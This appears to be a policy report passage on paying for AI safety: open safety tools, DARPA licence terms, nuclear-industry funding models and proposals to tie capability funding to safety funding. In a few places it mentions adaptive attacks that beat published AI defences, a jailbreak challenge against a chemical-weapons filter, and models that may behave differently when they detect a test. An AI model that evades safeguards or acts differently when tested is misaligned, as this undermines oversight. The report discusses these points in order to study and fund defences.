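A free tool can still be expensive to run. Each Petri conversation needs a strong model as auditor and another as judge, and the user pays for both. A university that picks Claude for these jobs pays Anthropic every time it runs the test. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that an open licence gives little real access to people who lack the necessary data, computing power and expertise. An international alliance certifies software and data as "digital public goods", but it had not certified any AI system when their report came out.

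### The case for openness

Free safety tools should spread faster than paid ones, which matters most when one careless developer can hurt everybody. Advocates of free safety technology often cite the three-point seat belt, which cars still use. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed it, and Volvo began fitting it in 1959. The company is said to have let every other carmaker use the patent for free.

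Volvo's free patent removed one obstacle to the use of seat belts, but most of the increase in use seems to have come from laws that made drivers wear them. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about 14 per cent of American drivers used them. New York began to require drivers to wear belts in December 1984, other states followed, and by 1987 the figure was 42 per cent. Most retellings of the free patent also seem to rest on Volvo's own account, and Bohlin's three-point belt wasn't the first. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented one in 1955, though Bohlin's was simpler to fasten.

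AI safety may need the same combination. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities. They judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In child protection, for instance, they thought the science was fairly mature and the main obstacles were standardization and adoption. Free tools help with adoption only where cost or permission stops people.

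Openness also lets outsiders check the tool itself. A typical filter scores how likely each message is to be harmful, and the customer chooses the score at which the filter blocks a message. A researcher needs the scores to compare two filters fairly, because one may do better at a strict setting and the other at a lenient one. François and colleagues note that some commercial services return no scores, so researchers can't calculate the standard measure of accuracy. With an open filter, they can run as many messages as they like and read every score.

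Free safety tools save small developers money, particularly if they build on open models. Closed models usually come with filters that the seller maintains, but developers who run open models have to find and install their own. François and colleagues found, however, that many of the free tools duplicate one another and don't work together, so a start-up that uses three of them may still have to pay an engineer to connect them.

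Free tools are also easier for rival companies to use. If Anthropic offered Petri only as a service on its own computers, OpenAI would have to give a competitor access to any unreleased model it wanted to test. Because the code is free, OpenAI can download it and run it privately. It can also keep using an old version if it dislikes a new one, whereas the owner of a service can change it at any time and make new scores impossible to compare with old ones.

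Even when tools are open, people can still depend on large companies. Smith and colleagues warn that a company can use a free tool to strengthen its position, because other people adapt their software to the company's way of doing things. They cite PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models that began at Meta and has shaped how much of the field works. A safety tool whose only developers work for one frontier company could similarly shape what everyone else thinks a safety test should look like.

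### What taxpayers get back

Taxpayers who have paid for a tool have a strong claim to use it without paying again. Two programmes at DARPA, the American defence research agency, handle this differently.

The first combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can verify a system's answers with logical proofs, according to DARPA's *CLARA*. Each team can get up to $2 million over two years. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that software and algorithms from the programme "should be open sourced". DARPA also has a "very strong preference" for open data, since the teams will share their results at workshops and hackathons. It refers applicants to the full call for proposals for the exact licence terms. According to Granted's *DARPA Launches CLARA Program for High-Assurance AI Systems*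 (2026), the licence must allow commercial use, and DARPA prefers Apache 2.0.

One applicant noted that these plans might discourage teams from helping each other, because only the best team at each hackathon wins a bonus of about $30,000. DARPA replied that it might give credit for using other teams' work but wanted to keep the rules simple. The bonuses probably won't matter much because they are so small compared with the main awards.

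DARPA's terms for AI Forge, its programme for university research, are looser. *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, says that participants in the programme's forum are to share the intellectual property from each project, "preferably under liberal open-source licensing" such as the MIT licence. It tells universities that can't accept shared ownership rules not to respond.

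The word "preferably" leaves room for results to be shared only within the forum, which consists of universities, government bodies and frontier companies. If a university shared a new monitoring tool that way, OpenAI could use it but a hospital or a start-up could not, although taxpayers had funded the research. DARPA calls the research "pre-competitive", meaning that rivals can do it together before they compete on products. That is a fair reason to let the companies in, but not to keep everybody else out. However, the request for information isn't a binding contract, and nobody will know how the rule works until the first projects finish.

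The choice between the two licences also affects patents. Apache 2.0 lets users use any patents that contributors hold on their own code, but withdraws that right from users who sue claiming that the code infringes a patent. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, so a university could publish code under it and later claim that users needed a separate patent licence, though a court might decide that the university had already given permission. Apache is probably the better choice for a funder who wants companies to adopt a tool without asking their lawyers.

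DARPA's GARD programme, on defending AI models against deliberate deception, also used public money to improve an existing free tool, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. Because so many tools overlap, improving an existing one may often be better value than paying for a new one.

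### Objections to openness

The most serious objection to openness is that attackers can study an open defence. Someone with a copy of a filter can try a million disguised requests at home and use one that works. On a company's own service, the failed attempts might get the account closed. Defenders of openness cite a rule of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883: a good system stays secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. But this only partly answers the objection, because an AI filter has no short key that its owner can replace after a break-in.

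A better argument for making safety tools free is that defences nobody has attacked properly have a poor record. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers could discover these weaknesses only because the designers had published their methods. A company that kept a similar defence secret might have gone on trusting it.

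To block the most dangerous requests, a company can publish its filtering method, keep its own trained filter private, and invite people to attack it. Anthropic did this in February 2025 with a filter against questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels. This approach seems the right compromise for a large company, but a small developer who can't afford a private filter is still better off with an open one than with none.

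Published test questions end up on the web and then in training data. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. Memorization is a worse problem in safety tests, because a model that has seen the questions might pass a test of honesty without being any more honest.

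This is a good reason to hide the questions, but not the software, because anyone can run Inspect with questions that never leave their own computers. However, outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes. A tester can partly fix this by publishing each set after replacing it, so that others can at least check the old results.

Some safety methods also make AI more capable. Hacking tasks written to measure a danger can also be used to train the next model, and direct preference optimization helped make better products. Whether to share such work depends on what is being shared. The participants in Singapore thought that rivals could share certain ways of verifying claims, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, because these bring little competitive advantage and an accident at one company hurts them all. They compared this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but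 cooperate on safety information. Their list did not include sensitive intellectual property.

Training methods are harder to judge, because keeping one secret might slow a rival for a few months but would also deny the rival whatever safety the method brings. Publishing seems better for a method like direct preference optimization, which other groups would probably have found soon anyway.

The last of these objections is that inventors need a reward. Most people who build safety tools already have one, because a government, a company or a donor pays their salary whether or not the tool makes money. The objection is stronger for a start-up with investors, but a start-up can give away its code and charge for running it, adapting it or explaining the results. Red Hat sold support for free software, and IBM bought the company for about $34 billion in 2019. Few safety start-ups will do as well,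 and the approach won't suit a tool that is costly to develop but so easy to use that nobody needs help with it.

### Who looks after free software?

Free software can decay when nobody pays for its upkeep. A well-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. A feature added in 2012 let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message along with the message's length. The second computer would then send the same message back. But OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one letter, claim that it was 64,000 letters long, and receive the letter followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

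A flaw in OpenSSL, a free security tool, went unnoticed for about two years, until April 2014. By then it affected roughly half a million websites that people had good reason to think were secure. Hardly anybody had the job of reading the code, although it was open to everyone. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, even though some of the richest companies in the world relied on it. Soon afterwards about a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to support neglected software of this kind. Some of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

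Attackers can also target overworked volunteers. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years helping the sole maintainer of XZ Utils, a free compression program, and gradually won control over its releases. In early 2024 that person added a hidden backdoor that could have given access to a vast number of servers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it after noticing that his logins were taking half a second too long. He could trace the cause because the software was open, which is a point in favour of openness, but he was lucky to notice the delay.

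AI safety tools probably need even more maintenance than OpenSSL. Test software needs updating whenever companies change how they offer their models, and a filter that worked last year may fail against this year's jailbreaks. AI developers also tend to move on quickly. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Hugging Face, where developers gather around a new model and soon leave for the next one. It also cites a study which found that 1 per cent of the models there received 99 per cent of the downloads. These findings are about models, but if safety tools follow the same pattern, a funder could serve most users by maintaining a few tools well.

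Maintenance is cheap by the standards of this field. IFP's estimate for the American testing centre used $350,000 a year per person. At that rate, two maintainers would cost $700,000 a year, less than half of what one AI Forge project could receive in the first round. France has funded such work before, paying the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine learning toolkit with more than 3.5 billion downloads, as part of its national AI strategy, according to Smith and colleagues. By contrast, an AI Forge project ends after 12 months, and the published rules don't specify who will maintain the software after that.

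### Between free and owned

Full openness and full ownership aren't the only choices. The table compares five arrangements that fall between them.

| Arrangement | What others get | How the inventor gets paid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent pledge | Use of the invention without fear of a lawsuit | By selling something else | The owner sets the conditions and can keep code and data secret |
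| Prize | The winning tool, if the rules require publication | A lump sum | Losers bear their own costs, and upkeep is often left out |
| Public purchase | Whatever the government buys and releases | An agreed price | Nobody knows the right price |
| Delayed release | The tool or finding, but later | Sales or a head start in the meantime | The tool may be out of date by then |
| Vetted access | The tool, for approved users only | Fees, or nothing | Someone has to decide who qualifies |

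In 2014, Tesla pledged not to sue anyone who used its electric car patents "in good faith". Its later terms deny that protection to any company that has asserted its own patents against Tesla, so a carmaker that relies on the pledge has to give up enforcing its patents against Tesla. A similar pledge would do less for AI safety than it did for cars, because an engineer can take a car apart to see how it works, but a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who can't see a safety tool's code.

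Prizes have worked better for software. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. The winners received $4 million, and DARPA had the finalists publish their systems for anyone to use. It also set aside $1.4 million to help integrate the systems into software that hospitals, utilities and similar services rely on. Other prize funders would do well to set aside such money, because it pays for some of the tedious work that follows a prize.

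A government can also buy an invention and give it away. In 1839 the French government gave Louis Daguerre a pension of 6,000 francs a year for his method of photography, gave a smaller one to his late partner's son, and released the method to the world. Daguerre had patented it in England a few days earlier, so people there still had to pay to use it. Setting the price is difficult, and in 1998 the economist Michael Kremer suggested using an auction. Companies would bid for a patent, and the government would use the bids to estimate its value, pay the inventor that amount plus a fixed markup, and usually make the invention free to use. Occasionally it would sell the patent to the highest bidder instead, to give companies a reason to bid honestly.

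The government's markup on the highest bid would have to be large for safety tools, because bidders ignore benefits they can't charge for. In the invented example, a scheming detector is worth 30 to each of five companies and 200 to the public, so no bidder would offer more than 150. If the detector had cost 200 to develop, the government would have to add at least a third to the highest bid for the inventor to break even.

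Release can be delayed for days or years. Google's security researchers normally give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Some companies release tools under a licence that lets people read the code immediately but requires payment for commercial use until a set date, at most four years away. Ninety days is a sensible delay for a new jailbreak, since the developers of the affected models can use the time to respond. Four years is too long for most AI safety tools, which would be outdated by then. For example, a filter built in 2022 would not have been designed to handle AI agents.

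Vetted access suits the tools that would most help attackers if they were public. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College developed in 2009, turns a picture into a kind of fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known images of child abuse. Microsoft lets approved organizations use it for free but doesn't publish the code, to keep abusers from working out how to alter a picture so that it no longer matches. In 2019, Facebook published the code of a similar tool, PDQ, which any small website can install without asking permission.

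Whoever vets applicants can influence who checks the tool. A company might approve friendly researchers quickly and keep its critics waiting, limiting their access while refusing almost no one. A university consortium or a government institute would be a better vetter if it had to answer within a few weeks and explain each refusal.

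## How do nuclear regulators make industry pay for safety?

Nuclear regulators charge power companies for inspections, and a few countries, such as Finland, also charge them for safety research. The law makes payment a condition of holding a licence. Contrary to a popular claim, no country appears to fix a ratio between spending on reactor development and spending on safety research. Charging through licences works because nobody may run a reactor without one, whereas no American or European law requires a licence to train an AI model.

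### Fees for inspections and licences

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. Congress sets its budget each year, and a 2019 law requires the NRC to recover almost all of that budget, minus some excluded items, from the companies it regulates. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the budget at $971.5 million and the exclusions at $152.6 million. After small billing adjustments, the industry must pay $818.8 million, or 84 per cent of the budget.

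Companies pay service fees for the hours NRC staff spend on their applications and inspections. These fees should bring in $188.2 million, and annual fees from licence holders make up the remaining $630.6 million. An operating reactor owes $5,879,000 a year, including $325,000 towards the oversight of used fuel and closed reactors, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time, this comes to about 75 cents per megawatt-hour, a small part of the price of electricity.

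The NRC calculates its hourly rate roughly like this:

*hourly rate = (pay of staff who work on cases + support and overheads − certain receipts) ÷ (number of those staff × 1,481 hours)*

The hourly rate the NRC charges companies rose from $318 to $337 in 2026, mainly because the agency expected to have about 121 fewer staff working on cases. Many of those leaving had taken a government offer to resign. Overheads didn't shrink as fast, so each remaining hour of work has to cover more of them, and companies can pay more per hour even as the regulator gets smaller.

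Taxpayers pay for the items excluded from industry fees. These include $14.4 million for homeland security, $13.7 million to cover fee exemptions for non-profit educational institutions, and $20.6 million for work on nuclear exports and international cooperation. Another $19.4 million lowers review fees to $154 an hour for companies that want to build advanced reactors. To encourage new designs, the public pays part of the cost of checking them, which is almost the opposite of making developers fund safety.

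The NRC also has a research office, which Congress created in 1974. Its staff and contractors study questions such as how reactor steel ages and whether the computer models used in safety analysis match experiments. The fee law doesn't reserve any share of the budget for this office, so the fees don't show how much research the NRC does. The law also lets the NRC fund relevant university research with taxpayer money, but the exclusions for 2026 include none.

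Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise recovers nearly all its costs from the industry, mostly by charging for its inspectors' time. It can also charge the industry for safety research it commissions. British companies therefore pay for research the regulator has decided it needs, while the Finnish state collects a set amount first and then invites researchers to propose projects.

### Finland's levy for safety research

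Finland has only five power reactors, too few to keep many specialists in work. Its 1987 Nuclear Energy Act (English translation, Finlex) requires companies to help pay for research so that, if a safety problem emerges that nobody could have foreseen, the authorities have the experts and equipment to analyse it without delay.

Until 2025 the yearly charge had two parts:

*charge = (rate per megawatt × thermal megawatts) + (percentage × waste liability)*

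Thermal megawatts measure a reactor's heat, which is about three times its electrical output. A company's waste liability is the estimated cost of dealing with its nuclear waste and dismantling its plant.

The two reactors at Fortum's Loviisa plant together produce about 3,000 thermal megawatts. At the 2019 rate of €570 per megawatt, the first part of Fortum's payment came to €1.71 million. This matches the €1.7 million given in the Finnish government's draft bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi ydinenergialain sekä Finanssivalvonnasta annetun lain 4 §:n* (2020). Fortum also paid about €1.5 million for waste research. This part was set at 0.13% of its liability, which implies a liability of about €1.15 billion.

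The Finnish parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act in 2026 (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026). The act splits the charge per megawatt into a basic fee of €480, capped at €270,000 per company, and an uncapped output fee of €240. It also lowers the charge on waste liability to 0.07%. The table applies each set of rates to Loviisa, keeping the liability at its 2019 level.

| Rates | Charge based on heat | Charge based on waste | Total |
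|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | €1.71 million | €1.50 million | €3.2 million |
| 2021 to 2025 | €1.17 million | €1.15 million | €2.3 million |
| 2026 Act | €0.99 million | €0.81 million | €1.8 million |

The charge has fallen by over 40 per cent, but the 2016 rates were unusually high because Finland was building new research facilities. The new Act doubles both the output fee and the percentage for reactor technology that is not in general use in Finland, presumably because researchers know less about such technology.

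In Finland, the two charges raised about €12.3 million in 2019. Of this, €1.8 million came from Fennovoima, a company that later abandoned its planned reactor. Companies had to start paying once the government approved a project in principle, so that the country could train people before the reactor opened. By 2023 the yearly total had fallen to €7.84 million, according to a government press release on Publicnow (2024). Under the new rates, and with the 2019 liabilities, Finland's two existing nuclear power companies would pay about €5.4 million.

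The money now goes to a national programme called SAFER2028. With contributions from research organizations, the total is more than €10 million a year for over 150 researchers, according to VTT's *New national research programme supports safe use of nuclear energy in Finland*. VTT, a state-owned research centre, was the largest recipient under the previous programmes. It received €9 million to €10 million a year between 2016 and 2019, including money for a new nuclear safety building, while the next largest, a university in Lappeenranta, received at most €700,000.

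A state fund awards the grants, so companies can't simply pay for the studies they like. The grants can't cover work directly connected with inspections or licence applications. But the new Act gives companies more influence than the old one did. The fund must ask licence holders for their views before it awards grants, whereas under the old law the ministry had to consult only the nuclear safety authority. The research now also aims to give licence holders, as well as the authorities, access to expertise. The old law required results to be publishable, while the new one gives priority to projects likely to produce widely useful knowledge.

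If the fund decides that it can't justify spending all the money, it must return the rest to the companies. This protects them from paying for pointless projects, but it also means that they save money when the fund approves less research. (A dissenting opinion on the bill, published by STT Info, a Finnish press release service, complained that the government had written it with energy companies' interests in view, though it was not discussing the research levy.)

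### Money for waste, demolition and accidents

Companies pay much larger sums into funds for future costs. Finland's waste fund held €2.8 billion at the end of 2023, more than 350 times what the research levy raised that year. Each company pays in enough to keep its share at a target set by the state, and gets back any surplus above it. Under the 1987 Act, each company also had to provide guarantees, such as credit insurance, for costs the fund didn't yet cover.

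American reactor owners have to save for demolition too. For a common type of reactor, the pressurized water reactor, with a thermal output of P megawatts, the NRC's minimum is:

*minimum = $75 million + $8,800 × P*

The formula applies to reactors of 1,200 to 3,400 megawatts and gives an amount in 1986 dollars, which owners must adjust for rising costs. A 3,000-megawatt reactor would need about $101 million before the adjustment. Engineers can work out such a formula because they know roughly how much steel and concrete a reactor contains and what removing that material costs.

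Setting aside money for work doesn't guarantee that anybody will do it. From 1983 to 2014, American nuclear companies paid the federal government a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to take away their used fuel. The fund has grown to more than $40 billion, but the government still has no permanent place to put the fuel. Courts have made the government pay companies billions of dollars in damages for failing to collect it.

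American reactor owners also share the cost of accidents. If one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, the owners of all the others may have to pay more than $150 million for each reactor they own. This gives every company a financial reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

These funds pay for cleanup and compensation, not for research on making reactors safer. AI has no close equivalent of used fuel, since deleting an old model costs almost nothing. The accident pool is a more useful comparison, because it makes companies share costs that a single company might be unable to pay.

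### Research and inspections run by the industry

American power companies also pay for joint safety work through their own organizations. The older one is the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The companies founded it in 1972, after senators had proposed a federal research programme funded by a tax on electricity, because they preferred to run the research themselves. Companies join voluntarily and pay for the programmes they want, which cover subjects from power lines to reactors. Much of EPRI's research is available only to members or to people who pay for it, so it is closer to a club good than a public good.

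In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, staff at a similar reactor in Ohio had dealt with the same kind of fault, but nobody had made sure the operators at Three Mile Island knew about it. A frontier AI company could repeat that failure if it knew of a fault in its training tasks and didn't tell rivals whose tasks had the same fault.

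By the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American nuclear operator joined. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant. It watches people work, compares what it sees with best practice elsewhere, and gives the plant a grade. INPO also collects reports of faults and tells other plants what to check.

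INPO's members can press a company to improve, although INPO can't close a plant. Their chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had warned the company about the plant for years. After the shutdown, it criticized the managers directly to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

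The public can't read INPO's reports. Companies argue that staff speak more freely when journalists and lawyers won't see what they said, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep such reports secret. Keeping them secret is a reasonable way to learn from mistakes, but it doesn't help people who want to know whether their local plant is safe. Frontier AI companies have not set up anything as demanding as INPO. Their AI Safety Fund pays for some outside research, but it doesn't send staff from one company to inspect another.

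### Does any country fix a ratio?

The US Atomic Energy Commission both developed and regulated nuclear power until critics persuaded Congress that the two jobs conflicted. In 1974 Congress gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy. The two budgets have been separate since then, and no rule requires a set amount of safety research funding for each dollar spent on new reactors.

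Finland bases its research levy on a plant's heat and waste, so the levy isn't tied to what the owner spends on development either. If Fortum doubled its budget for designing new reactors, its levy would stay the same until it applied to build one.

The budget split in Euratom, the European Union's nuclear research programme, looks more like a ratio. Euratom has €222 million for fusion and €108 million for fission, safety and radiation protection in 2026 and 2027, according to EOC's *€330 M investment to accelerate fusion energy and support nuclear technologies*. But this is a two-year budget decision, and the smaller amount isn't only for safety.

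South Korea probably comes closest to the popular claim. Its nuclear operator pays 1.2 won per kilowatt-hour into a research fund that supports both reactor technology and safety. The operator therefore pays more when it generates more nuclear power, but some of the money goes to capability research, and the levy itself doesn't set how much goes to safety.

### Have these arrangements made reactors safer?

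American reactors have become much more reliable since Three Mile Island. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and now it has fewer than one. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent since the early 2000s.

It is hard to know how much of this is due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, companies improved training, and some of the worst plants closed. The best argument for INPO is that it spread good habits from one plant to another, which is what a weakest-link problem needs. But a plant that shuts down less often earns more, so companies had reason to improve even without INPO.

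There is even less evidence about Finland's levy. Finland has had no serious reactor accident, but neither have most countries with so few reactors. The programme clearly employs specialists whom the authorities can consult, which was its stated purpose and a more modest aim than preventing accidents.

### Can a regulator stay independent of the companies that pay it?

A regulator that gets most of its money from an industry might be lenient with it. The NRC has some protection, because Congress sets its budget and companies can't withhold their fees when they dislike a decision. But an AI company that pays an evaluator under a private contract can choose not to renew it.

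Industry can still put pressure on the regulator through politics. Companies that pay for inspections have reason to ask Congress for fewer inspectors. If several reactors close, the remaining owners either each pay more or demand a smaller budget for the regulator. A May 2025 executive order also directed the NRC to cap its service fees, and the new fee rule does so for requests that need a final safety evaluation. The NRC expects the caps to make its work more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes new reactors, supports fee reform but doubts that the caps will do this. Annual fees have to cover whatever service fees don't, so other reactor owners might end up paying for a difficult review.

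The best-known American case of leniency, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, was not obviously caused by the fees. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down quickly so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the NRC let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the delay.

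Public funding doesn't guarantee that a regulator is independent of industry. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry later found that the industry had captured its regulators. Who can dismiss a regulator's staff, cut its budget or overrule its decisions probably matters more than whether its money comes from taxes or fees.

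### The criticism that AI borrows only the nuclear vocabulary

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, object to the nuclear comparison for a different reason. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and safety organizations compare AI with nuclear power to show how dangerous AI is, but drop the limits on risk that made nuclear engineering strict.

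Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on civilian reactors, is an example of the older approach. He thought engineers could measure a risk, but that in a democracy the decision to accept it belonged to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to ordinary risks that people already accept.

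With an agreed limit on risk, an engineer can say whether a reactor is safe enough. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that governments haven't agreed on a limit for AI, so companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, which they call "safety revisionism". In older industries, for example, a "safety case" is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use. They say AI developers use the term without any agreed standard of what is safe enough. They are most worried about military uses, where an unreliable model could kill soldiers or civilians and give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

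This criticism identifies a gap in proposals for AI levies. A levy can fund better tests, but it doesn't set the result a model must achieve before anybody may use it. Without that standard, companies could release any model they liked, even if the government collected billions for safety research.

The criticism oversimplifies the history of nuclear power, though. The NRC didn't adopt its general safety goals until 1986, when most of today's American reactors were already running or under construction. Starr was hardly a neutral adviser, since he had run a company that built reactors and later became EPRI's first president.

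Numerical limits are also harder to apply to AI. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of thousands of similar pumps, and combine that figure with the failure rates of other parts. Nobody has comparable records for a new model that may behave differently when it detects a test. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly reply that a model without such records should be kept out of weapons and power stations rather than exempted from a limit.

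### Which conditions does AI meet?

The most important condition for making nuclear companies pay is the compulsory licence. Fortum can't refuse to pay Finland's levy and keep running its reactors, because the state that collects the levy also licenses them. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking its rules, but they don't need a licence before they start training. AI testing in the United States is voluntary. A government could require a licence or collect a charge through the tax system, but either would need a new law.

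Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few operators. Two companies run all of Finland's power reactors, and a handful of companies train the most capable Western models, so it would be easy to bill each of them. But AI training, unlike a reactor, can move abroad, so a company could train its next model in another country. Smaller developers can also modify a powerful open model without appearing on a list of frontier companies.

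Governments can only partly measure an AI company's output. A thermal megawatt means the same thing in every reactor, and a plant's thermal power hardly changes over its life, so Finland can set the rate in law for years. Governments could measure the computing power a company uses to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. A charge based on computing power would therefore track how much a company spends more closely than how dangerous its models are.

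Nuclear hazards are much better understood than AI hazards. Engineers know what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water, and instruments can detect tiny amounts of radiation. Some AI hazards are also fairly clear, such as help with cyberattacks, but researchers still disagree about how likely a model is to scheme and how to detect it. This uncertainty hinders setting limits more than it hinders paying for research. Finland's levy funds research partly to prepare for problems that nobody has foreseen, and a field with more of these problems needs such research even more.

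American power companies also had an advantage over AI companies. When they founded EPRI and INPO, state regulators usually let them add reasonable costs to electricity bills. Most were also local monopolies that rarely competed for customers, so they lost little by sharing safety lessons. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and one of them might gain business from a rival's accident.

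AI companies might still cooperate if they expected a serious accident at one company to halt work at every company. Three Mile Island had roughly that effect on nuclear power, because the NRC stopped granting new licences for about a year and every operator faced new rules. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause some of its own training, but no regulator made its rivals do the same.

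## Should governments tie capability funding to safety funding?

Governments should reserve a modest share of their own AI money for safety research, and most could start without a new law. A levy on AI companies would raise far more, but it needs legislation, and the field couldn't spend several billion dollars well in the first year. No law seems to require either measure for AI yet. The best-known proposal, that a third of AI research budgets should go to safety, states a priority but is too vague to enforce.

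### Public money and private money

A funding link is any rule that requires money for AI capability to come with a set amount or share for AI safety. Some proposals attach a condition to public support, such as a grant or free time on a state supercomputer, and anyone who objects can turn the support down. Others would require companies to spend their own money on safety or pay it to the state.

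Conditions on public money are easier to adopt but apply to much less spending. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research in the early 2020s, a third of which is about $267 million. A 1 per cent charge on what four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise 27 times as much as that third.

Frontier companies take few research grants, so a rule about grants would hardly affect them. But they get other public help, such as the sales tax exemptions that more than 30 American states give data centres. A state could require companies that claim the exemption to pay part of the saving into a safety fund.

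### Five designs

| Design | Who pays | Who spends the money | What law it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of public AI grants | Taxpayers | Researchers whom the agency picks | Often none, though a statute would make the share last |
| Safety condition on public computing | Taxpayers, and other users who get less time | Teams that use the machine | Usually none, only new terms of use |
| Matched funding | The government and a company or donor | An independent fund | Approval of the government's half in a budget |
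| Tax credit | Taxpayers, through lost revenue | The company | A change to tax law |
| Levy on revenue or compute | AI companies, and partly their customers | A state fund or regulator | A tax law, or a statute that permits the charge |

If governments reserve a fixed share of AI funding for safety, the definition of safety matters more than the percentage. About 10 to 15 per cent of NSF's AI funding went to "trustworthy AI" between 2018 and 2022, but programmes specifically for that purpose received only about 2.5 per cent. A rule reserving 5 per cent would therefore change nothing under the broad definition and double the funding under the narrow one. The Federation of American Scientists notes that terms such as "safe AI" and "trustworthy AI" have no precise meaning. Federal strategies in 2016 and 2019 both stressed trustworthiness, but the share of NSF's AI funding that went to it showed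 no clear trend between 2018 and 2022, so the strategies apparently had little effect on funding.

Governments could fund public computing on the condition that some of its time is reserved for safety research. Ten per cent of Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer, would be about 545 processors, or 4.8 million processor-hours a year. The European Union could do this on a larger scale. Its InvestAI initiative aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called AI gigafactories, according to CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*. Reserving 5 per cent of the gigafactories would give safety researchers the use of about €1 billion worth of equipment. Alternatively, operators of public computers could require safety tests for every large training run and exempt small projects.

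Under matched funding, the government might add £1 for every £1 a company gives to an independent fund. The Alignment Project already combines public and company money, though without a fixed ratio. Matching attracts companies that want their gift to go further, but it lets them decide how big the programme gets. Some companies will claim the match for money they would have given anyway.

A tax credit leaves the choice of projects to the company. The United States has used one for neglected research since 1983, when drug companies could first claim half the cost of testing medicines for rare diseases. They can now claim a quarter. If a frontier company already spends $500 million on safety and gets a 20 per cent credit, taxpayers lose $100 million even if the company does nothing new. The government can reduce this waste by rewarding only spending above an earlier baseline, as the general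 American research credit does. A company with no taxable profit would still get nothing straight away.

A levy needs the most political support. American agencies can charge companies for a specific service, such as an inspection, but in 1974 the Supreme Court read those powers narrowly because taxation is a job for Congress. In Britain, the Gambling Act 2005 allowed ministers to impose a levy on betting companies, but ministers relied on voluntary donations for two decades. Since April 2025 the companies have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what they keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the proceeds goes to research through the national science funder, so bookmakers don't choose the studies. Governments could set up an AI levy in the same way.

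### The one-third proposal

The most widely cited target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper calls on big technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. It notes that only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, but doesn't explain why the right share is a third rather than a fifth or a half.

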